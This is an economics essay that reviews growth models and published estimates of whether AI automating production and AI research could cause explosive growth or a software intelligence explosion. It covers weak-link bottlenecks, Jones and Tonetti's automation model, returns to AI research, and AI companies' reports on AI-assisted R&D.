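Goods production raises a further problem. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth, and they are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do. But they object that the models need several assumptions to hold at once, among them fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, and enough demand for the output to keep firms investing.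 If people spend less on what AI makes cheap and more on personal services or scarce land, the economic feedback loop weakens.

They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7% a year would double incomes in 15 years. They have also bet that US income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Winning the bet would provide little evidence about the six-year simulation unless AI had taken over software research almost immediately.

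### Other models

Halperin, Korinek and their co-authors leave it to the reader to decide how much AI will automate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tries to predict this in its GATE model (2025). In GATE, spending on AI buys computing power and better software, which together determine the share of tasks that AI can do. Automation then raises output, and investors decide how much of it to put back into AI. This gives a complete path from today's spending to future growth, but it requires an extra assumption about how much computing power it takes to automate each task, for which there is very little evidence.

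Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* introduces a less formal 2023 article by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They ask whether AI could make growth about ten times as fast as is usual in today's leading economies, and go through the objections one at a time. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but don't think anyone should be highly confident of it. They are less sure about regulation, the pace of automation, and inputs that are hard to expand quickly, such as land and energy. None of these factors appears in the explosion condition, so a more precise estimate of β would do little to resolve these uncertainties.

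*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, models a nearer horizon than Korinek's earlier work. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth.

Automating half of cognitive work gives 15% growth in one model, while automating 13% of all tasks gives infinite growth in another. The results differ mainly because the 13% threshold describes where growth would end up if the feedback loops had unlimited time to run, whereas the scenarios behind the 15% figure stop in 2030. The 15% figure is more useful for planning the next few years, and even that is far outside historical experience.

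### How close the loops are to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough test of whether AI software has already passed the point where its progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They estimate that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by about the same percentage. A one-point gain is therefore enough to produce the next one if it makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

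They estimate the actual effect at about 9%, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. The software loop would contribute about 0.6 of the 1 that the explosion condition requires. They think the effect has been growing and don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold, though they stress how uncertain both the data and the model are.

If 0.6 is roughly right, the other sectors would have to supply the remaining 0.4. With the original β values, automating about 8% of chip research would be enough, as would automating about 6% of the tasks in chip research, general research and goods production together. These shares are small, but there is little sign of such automation outside the AI companies so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over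 the previous three years.

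## Models in which slow tasks hold back growth

People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes the difference to the tasks that people still have to do. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

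Economists use the term "weak link" for an essential task that improves slowly. Davidson and his co-authors mostly set weak links aside by assuming an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. With σ below 1, AI can still speed up growth, but the acceleration may take decades.

### Why unlimited output of one task is not enough

Take an economy with two tasks, each of which initially accounts for half of total costs. If X and Z are the amounts of each task, the standard equation for combining them is:

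output = (½ × X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 1 ÷ (½ ÷ X + ½ ÷ Z). As X grows without limit, ½ ÷ X approaches zero and output approaches 2 × Z. In the table, Z stays at 1 while X rises.

| Output of the first task (X) | Total output, σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1.34 |
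| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.35 |

When σ is 0.3, doubling the first task achieves most of the gain possible from that task. Any further progress has to come from the second task.

Michael Kremer gave this idea its best-known form in 1993 with his O-ring theory. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, even though the rest of the shuttle was working (Conversable Economist).

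### Baumol's cost disease and incomplete automation

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how work becomes more expensive when its productivity hardly grows while productivity elsewhere grows quickly, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still needs four musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did two centuries ago. The musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people still want both, they spend a growing share of their money on whatever improves slowly.

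The share of spending on tasks that improve quickly therefore shrinks. In the example with σ at 0.5, raising the first task's output tenfold cuts its share of spending from 50% to 9%, so improving it further adds little to total output.

Something similar happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the share of American business income earned by computing equipment rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously.

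Aghion, Jones and Jones used the same logic in 2019 to show how automation could continue indefinitely without explosive growth. In their model, neither machines nor workers get better at any particular task, and growth comes from giving more tasks to machines. Workers then concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output because those tasks were the scarce ones. If machines take over 1.4% of the remaining human tasks every year, people always have some tasks left. With σ at 0.3, output per worker eventually grows at a constant rate of 1.4 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2% a year.

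If automation stops short of the last few tasks, growth slows. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, which might include running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. Automating the 95% multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or by about 3.6 if σ is 0.3. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5%. Full automation leads to explosive growth, so the long-run outcome depends on whether machines can ever do a small group of tasks that nobody can yet identify.

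### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti first measure how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The firm saves nothing at first, because both cost the same, but it gains as the machine keeps improving. If the machine's cost falls by 4% a year relative to the worker's, the task costs about a third less after ten years than it would with the worker.

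This leads to their main equation:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline combines people's improvement at individual tasks with all other sources of TFP growth, such as better products. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew 1.2% a year, which is the sum, after rounding, of a baseline of −0.1% and 0.35 × 3.6%. Machines improved at individual tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did.

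Jones and Tonetti first calculate the baseline. Productivity growth that makes labour more effective averaged 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points of that growth, which leaves −0.1 points for everything in the baseline. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible because a graduate today without a computer would probably write essays little better than a graduate in 1950. The figures exclude the effect of more schooling.

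They also calculate how much TFP growth the economy would have lost if machines had kept improving but never taken over new tasks.

| Sector | Automation frozen in | Machines' lead over workers (points a year) | Share of later TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 5.5 | 57% |
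| Retail trade | 1987 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 3.8 | 50% |

The loss is large for private business because of the cost disease. As the tasks automated by 1950 became cheaper, capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, and better machines would have stopped mattering. The other losses are smaller partly because most of them start in 1987, leaving less time for the effect to build up.

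The figures in the table are lower bounds and rely on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks that use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The frozen scenario also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast without new uses to pay for the research, which is doubtful.

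### Unlimited output from part of the economy

Suppose AI makes the output of some tasks unlimited and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, is assumed to account for a third.

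| σ | Gain in GDP from unlimited software (2%) | From unlimited cognitive work (33%) | If cognitive work were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti round the central figure for cognitive work to 18%. According to Conversable Economist, in the published version of Jones's essay AI replaces cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs, and the gain is 19%. That gain matches a σ of 0.2.

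These gains are small partly because the formula keeps the output of the other tasks fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to other work. Suppose cognitive work, other work and capital each account for a third of GDP, σ is 0.3, and the displaced workers are as good at the other work as the people already doing it. Output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Changing occupations takes time, so the gain may be closer to 19% at first, but in either case it is finite and happens once.

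### When machines also do the research

Jones and Tonetti then model automation that speeds itself up. The economy spends part of its output on research. New ideas make machines much better and workers slightly better, and machines take over more tasks in both production and research.

The model uses the idea production function from Bloom and his co-authors, with λ = 1 and φ = −2, so β = 3. Ideas in the model therefore get harder to find at close to the rate measured for the whole economy, yet growth still accelerates.

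If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, each round of feedback between output and research is slightly smaller than the last. A 1% rise in output funds 1% more research, which eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent, because β is 3. The new ideas make machines about 1.4% more productive and workers about 0.2% more productive. After the economy has reinvested some of the gain in more machines, output is about 0.95% higher.

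In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The same first 1% then adds 2.06%, and growth becomes explosive.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Extra output from the first 1% | 0.95% | 2.06% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
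| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Long run | 19% a year | Infinite just before 2060 |

In the slower case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. The eventual 19% growth rate also requires the population to grow by 1% a year forever. With a constant population, growth in this case would eventually fade, though it would take a very long time.

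The long-run results in the table depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes even in the slower case. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts that explosion about two centuries away. In the slower case, the two paths look almost the same for 75 years, so steady growth for the rest of this century would not show which path the economy was on.

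These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper, and the fast case has since become faster. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 show growth reaching 13.0% if Moore's law applies everywhere. The blog Bayesian Investor describes a later version of the paper, with a σ of 0.2, in which growth reaches that rate by 2040. The slower case has changed less. In January, Jones and Tonetti put output 19% above its original trend in 2060, and in March they put it 13% above.

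### What sets the pace

Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula that estimates the strength of the feedback from historical data:

extra output from the first 1% ≈ (worker improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. With the computer industry's automation rate of about 4% a year, it is about 2.

β does not appear in the formula, because a model that has to fit the same history makes up for a higher β by giving each idea a larger effect on productivity. So as long as β is above zero and stays constant, the forecast depends on how fast machines take over tasks and how badly the remaining tasks hold back the rest. Economists could settle the exact value of β without learning much about which of the two cases is more likely.

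Growth could explode, however, if AI lowered β from 3 to 2 from now on and everything else stayed the same. An initial 1% increase in output would then lead to a further 1.4% increase, instead of 0.95%.

Part of the acceleration in the slower case may not come from AI. To match the historical data, Jones and Tonetti need a drag of 0.6 percentage points a year on TFP from unexplained sources, and they assume it gradually disappears. Removing it completely would add at least 0.6 points to growth, which is more than the entire rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. They do not report how much of the acceleration would remain if the drag continued.

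### How reliable are the inputs?

The weakest input is the automation rate. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated at various dates. They call this a "heroic measurement", and in January they warned that it was the key weak link in their results and that the numbers would change. They have since reduced their estimate of the machines' lead over workers from at least 5 points a year to at least 3.

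ChatGPT's answers imply that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true automation rate were half as high, machines would have reached about 64% by 2023, and asking a chatbot probably can't rule that out. But at that rate, the machines' lead over workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the unexplained baseline accounts for almost all TFP growth. The feedback in the rough formula falls from about 1 to about 0.6 if the other inputs stay the same.

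The list of tasks may also bias the measured automation rate, probably upward. For motor vehicles, for example, Jones and Tonetti asked only for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. This leaves out newer work, such as repairing computers, and people do much of that work. Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, which keeps the model simple but doesn't remove the problem.

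Jones and Tonetti assume a value for σ instead of measuring it. Their baseline of 0.3 draws on estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A review of many studies by Gechert and co-authors supports a value of 0.3, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for σ, because they include firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise. The falling income share of computers also suggests that σ is below 1.

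| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Share of TFP growth lost if automation had frozen in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Feedback by the rough formula | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A loss above 100% means that TFP would have fallen. Automation is important to past growth under all three values of σ, but the forecasts of future growth differ. With σ at 0.5, growth would eventually explode even if AI merely continued past patterns. I therefore trust the general result, that weak links delay the acceleration, much more than the forecast of 2.5% by 2075.

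### Weak links within research

Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that bottlenecks in research could limit the effect of AI on growth even when AI automates research and development. Jones and Tonetti explain that he also looks at the share of costs that AI takes over, but in the production of ideas instead of goods.

Suppose AI does half of all research work, measured by cost, and becomes infinitely good at it. If σ is 0.5, research effort doubles, which eventually raises TFP by 25% if β is 3.1. If σ is 0.3, effort rises by only 35% and TFP by about 10%. For computer chips, where β is 0.2, the same 35% increase in effort would more than quadruple the number of transistors.

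These figures again assume that the displaced researchers do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining half of the work and were equally good at it, research effort would rise fourfold with σ at 0.5, and TFP would rise by more than half. The gain then depends on whether more people can speed up the remaining work. Ten extra biologists can check more results, for example, but they can't finish a two-year clinical trial in a month.

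### Estimates for the next ten years

Other economists have estimated AI's effect over the next decade without modelling weak links in the long run. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points.

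Estimates like these multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving. If AI cuts costs by 15% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, TFP rises by 0.75% over the decade, or less than 0.1 points a year. If it cuts costs by 28% in a quarter of the economy, TFP rises by 7%, or about 0.7 points a year. Both are possible, and the gain depends mostly on how many tasks AI can do profitably within ten years. The value of σ hardly matters while the savings are small.

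The higher figure would be a large improvement on the 0.4% a year that TFP grew from 2005 to 2018. But neither estimate is much help in judging the restart reading, because multiplying tasks by savings leaves out any new ideas that AI might produce.

### Could AI automate the remaining tasks sooner?

Coey (2026) replied to the January version of the paper in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He finds the paper a very reasonable account of past automation, but thinks it is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect rapid growth from AI, because an economist could have written much the same model ten years ago.

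One of his objections is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks at once, whereas firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. That is true, but firms had the same reasons in the past, so the historical automation rate already includes the effects of this targeting. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment rather than population. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can already replace a worker completely in any task it is good enough to do, so digital workers would appear as faster automation. Coey also says AI might help scientists combine earlier work or search more efficiently, which would lower β or raise λ. That could make more difference than adding digital workers, although he says the evidence so far is anecdotal.

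He is right that the model has no separate feedback loop for AI research. The model by Davidson and his co-authors has one, but its baseline leaves out weak links. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. σ would then stop mattering for human labour, because people would no longer be the weak link, though energy and other physical limits might be. Bayesian Investor also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. That criticism is fair, but the forecast also requires general-purpose robots within a few years, and the evidence for rapid progress comes mainly from cognitive tasks.

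Jones offers two examples of how long the last tasks can take. A self-driving car won a desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later self-driving cars have not replaced most drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of the job. Both examples show that a system can be impressive at the main task years before it can do the whole job, though neither involves AI as general as today's.

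Electricity, antibiotics and computers didn't push American growth above 2% a year for long. Jones thinks these inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same. He also thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise growth, and he expects it to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

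## Measurements from AI research itself

Models of an AI-driven explosion depend on the value of β for AI software, which researchers have estimated from the history of chess engines, image recognition and language models. Most estimates lie between 0.25 and 1.2, far below the 3.1 for the US economy and close to the value at which AI research could just sustain its own acceleration. AI companies have also started to report how much their systems speed up their research. These reports measure the effect more directly, but most come from companies with an interest in the result.

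### The return to software research

Researchers usually report λ ÷ β instead of β. This ratio, the return to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when software gets the same result with half the computing power.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Progress then keeps accelerating if the return to research is above one and slows if it is below one.

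With a return only slightly above one, growth would accelerate slowly. Suppose software efficiency starts by growing 2.5-fold a year and researchers never duplicate each other's work. With a return of 1.07, the growth rate would take about eight years to double, and by then software would be about 40,000 times as efficient. With a return of 1.89, the growth rate would double within 14 months, after only a fourfold improvement in efficiency.

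Forethought points out that the return must eventually fall below one, for example as software approaches a physical limit. A slow acceleration might therefore end before anyone noticed it.

### Published estimates

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the long-run growth formula gives the return as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, the return is 1.

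Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, collects several estimates of the return in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated 0.83 for computer chess in 2024. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated a range of 1 to 4 in Forethought's 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion. For computer vision, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2, while Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.26. Ho and Whitfill also estimated 1.89 for language models. The last column of the table gives the β equivalent to each return, assuming no duplication.

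| Estimate | Field | Return | Range | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.2 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 | 0.25–1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.8 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.5 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.9 |

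Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) call the evidence that Erdil and his co-authors gathered imperfect and mixed. Ho and Whitfill argued in the title of their article that the debate "needs experiments".

Much of the uncertainty comes from what counts as research effort. The next table keeps Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year, and changes only the measure of effort.

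| What counts as research effort | Growth per year | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.07 |
| The same staff, plus computing power for experiments | 3.2-fold | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 1.2-fold | 4.4 |

Headcount at a company that hires quickly may overstate the growth of research effort, because the company also uses ideas from universities and rivals, whose staff grow more slowly. But headcount alone also leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments, which understates the growth of effort. The true value could be above or below one.

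The method also assumes steady growth, but AI companies have hired rapidly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If new staff take a few years to produce results, their work has not yet produced its full efficiency gains, and the ratio understates the true return.

### Efficiency and capability

A single return treats all researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the standard idea production function, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, and enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress.

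Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. People do the remaining tasks, every task is essential, and the numbers of people and computers stay fixed. Progress can then sustain its own acceleration only if both of these exceed one:

efficiency return = λ × η ÷ β

capability return = λ × μ ÷ ((1 − σ) × β)

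When AI technology improves by one percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks is σ.

Weak links limit how much efficiency alone can achieve. If σ is 0.61 and AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold.

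Capability alone also fails, because computing power limits how much research AI can do. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 100 more. If AI learns more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and its research effort can never exceed that of 200 people.

#### Measuring efficiency

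Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast efficiency grows. He gives half the weight to a study of the price of running AI models, because lower running costs would let a company run more AI researchers.

| What becomes more efficient | Gain per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Training a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
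| Training, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |

The average rate is 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, and research staff grow at 0.86 a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives the efficiency return of 1.07.

The return depends heavily on how Tadepalli weighted the four estimates. Equal weights would give 0.92, and leaving out the third estimate would give 1.26. The third estimate comes from Gundlach and co-authors, who retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but 2,700-fold came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. A software explosion has to happen without more computing power, so gains of that kind might slow down when the theory requires them to continue.

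The price data are also limited, covering a small set of openly available models over about a year and a half, while the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022.

#### Measuring capability

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people need for a set of software and research tasks. It then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

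Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He also estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Better software alone therefore shrinks the human share at a rate of 1.16 a year, and the capability return is:

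1.16 ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

This return looks comfortably above one, but the inputs are weak. The estimate of how much work consists of long tasks uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli fits the data from one hour upwards instead, the return falls to about 1.4. It falls by about as much if σ is zero, and no direct estimate of σ exists. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, unlike much real research.

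#### A result close to even

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges he considers plausible. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of them. In another 37%, only a low efficiency return held progress back, and in 7%, only a low capability return did. The efficiency return ranged from 0.45 to 2.52 and the capability return from 0.60 to 8.22.

He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all of the other five inputs would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

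The model leaves out two things that could change the result in opposite directions. It omits the need for computing power to run experiments, which might stop an explosion. It also assumes that AI never does every task. If AI did, weak links among human tasks would no longer matter, and efficiency alone would decide the outcome.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI companies test new ideas by training models, and a software explosion has to make do with the computers that already exist. Millions of AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu ask how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their model, the condition for an explosion with fixed computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two:

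| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ greater than β, so a return above one |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's weight in research greater than β |
| Below 1 | β below zero |

If β were below zero, even a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So if σ is below one, a return of 1.07 or even 1.89 would not be enough for an explosion.

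They estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought much more computing power per employee, as they should have if computing power and labor are good substitutes. The estimated σ is 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to computing prices goes with about 2.6% more computing power per employee.

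Whitfill and Wu then repeat the calculation with the number of large experiments in place of raw computing power. They reason that researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, which keep growing. They estimate σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

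The two results differ because computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing power halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it. A full-sized experiment then costs five times as much as before. Suppose companies respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on computing. In the first calculation, they are buying more of something that got cheaper, which suggests substitution. In the second, large experiments got more expensive, and companies paid more for them because they could not do without them.

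Neither result is reliable. The data consist of 27 annual observations, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In another estimate for OpenAI that year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 90% of research and development computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the results, but if the ratio changed a lot over time, both could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

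Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The first is more optimistic and uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. This is a reason to doubt the first estimate.

AI could also ease the computing bottleneck itself. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many. A single improvement of this kind would produce only a burst of progress, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments could make computing power much less of a constraint.

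### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and his co-authors take a different approach, in which they avoid specifying exactly how people, AI and experiments combine. They multiply three quantities that AI companies could in principle measure, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds one:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency

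Capability again means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return to research 1. Their threshold of 15% more research effort per point depends on that assumption. From engineers' reports, they infer an increase of 9% per point.

Their conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends on how fast efficiency is growing. The published estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for all software improvements combined, with 2.5-fold for training the largest models.

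| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a 9% gain is already more than enough.

Their paper also gives a second way to estimate the extra research effort, which points in the opposite direction. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the gain per point should equal the share of the budget spent on running AI, multiplied by between 15% and 30%. A company that spent a tenth of its budget on running AI would gain only 1.5% to 3% per point, and it would have to spend at least half to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors have almost no data on this share but think it is probably still low. So either engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, or companies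 should be spending far more on it.

Companies do seem to be spending more. Cunningham and his co-authors quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This supports their view that the feedback is strengthening. But the share can't grow 100-fold again unless it is still below 1%, so some of the recent gain comes from a one-time shift in computing power. The shift also means that total research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimated return.

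In a note published by METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they ask AI companies to publish data on efficiency, spending on each research input, and the share of technical advances that come from AI.

### What AI companies report

Most figures on AI's contribution to AI research come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but does not yet have a system that designs its own successor. According to figures that Cunningham and his co-authors cite, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff using a preview of the company's Claude Mythos model estimated that they were about four times as productive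 as they would have been without AI. Technical workers in a METR survey gave lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times.

Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since AI can produce a lot of code that adds little. People also judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and recommended larger samples and more detailed questions for Anthropic's staff surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and objected that the report's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

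Controlled experiments should give better evidence, but they are getting harder to run. In an early 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to do their work when they used AI tools. METR began a larger experiment that August, but more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) therefore considers the new data unreliable and thinks the data probably understate the benefit of AI.

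Anthropic published a broader index in September 2026. As Tadepalli describes it, Anthropic sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. By Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings task by task.

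The index allows a rough check on Tadepalli's capability return. If the share of work that people lead fell from 99% to 74% in half a year, it shrank at a rate of about 0.58 a year. Attributing 46% of this decline to software, as he does for time horizons, gives a capability return of about 0.8 instead of 3.45. AI can probably do some tasks that Anthropic doesn't yet let it lead, so this figure is likely too low. Still, the capability condition looks much less certain to hold when the evidence comes from a company's actual work instead of test tasks.

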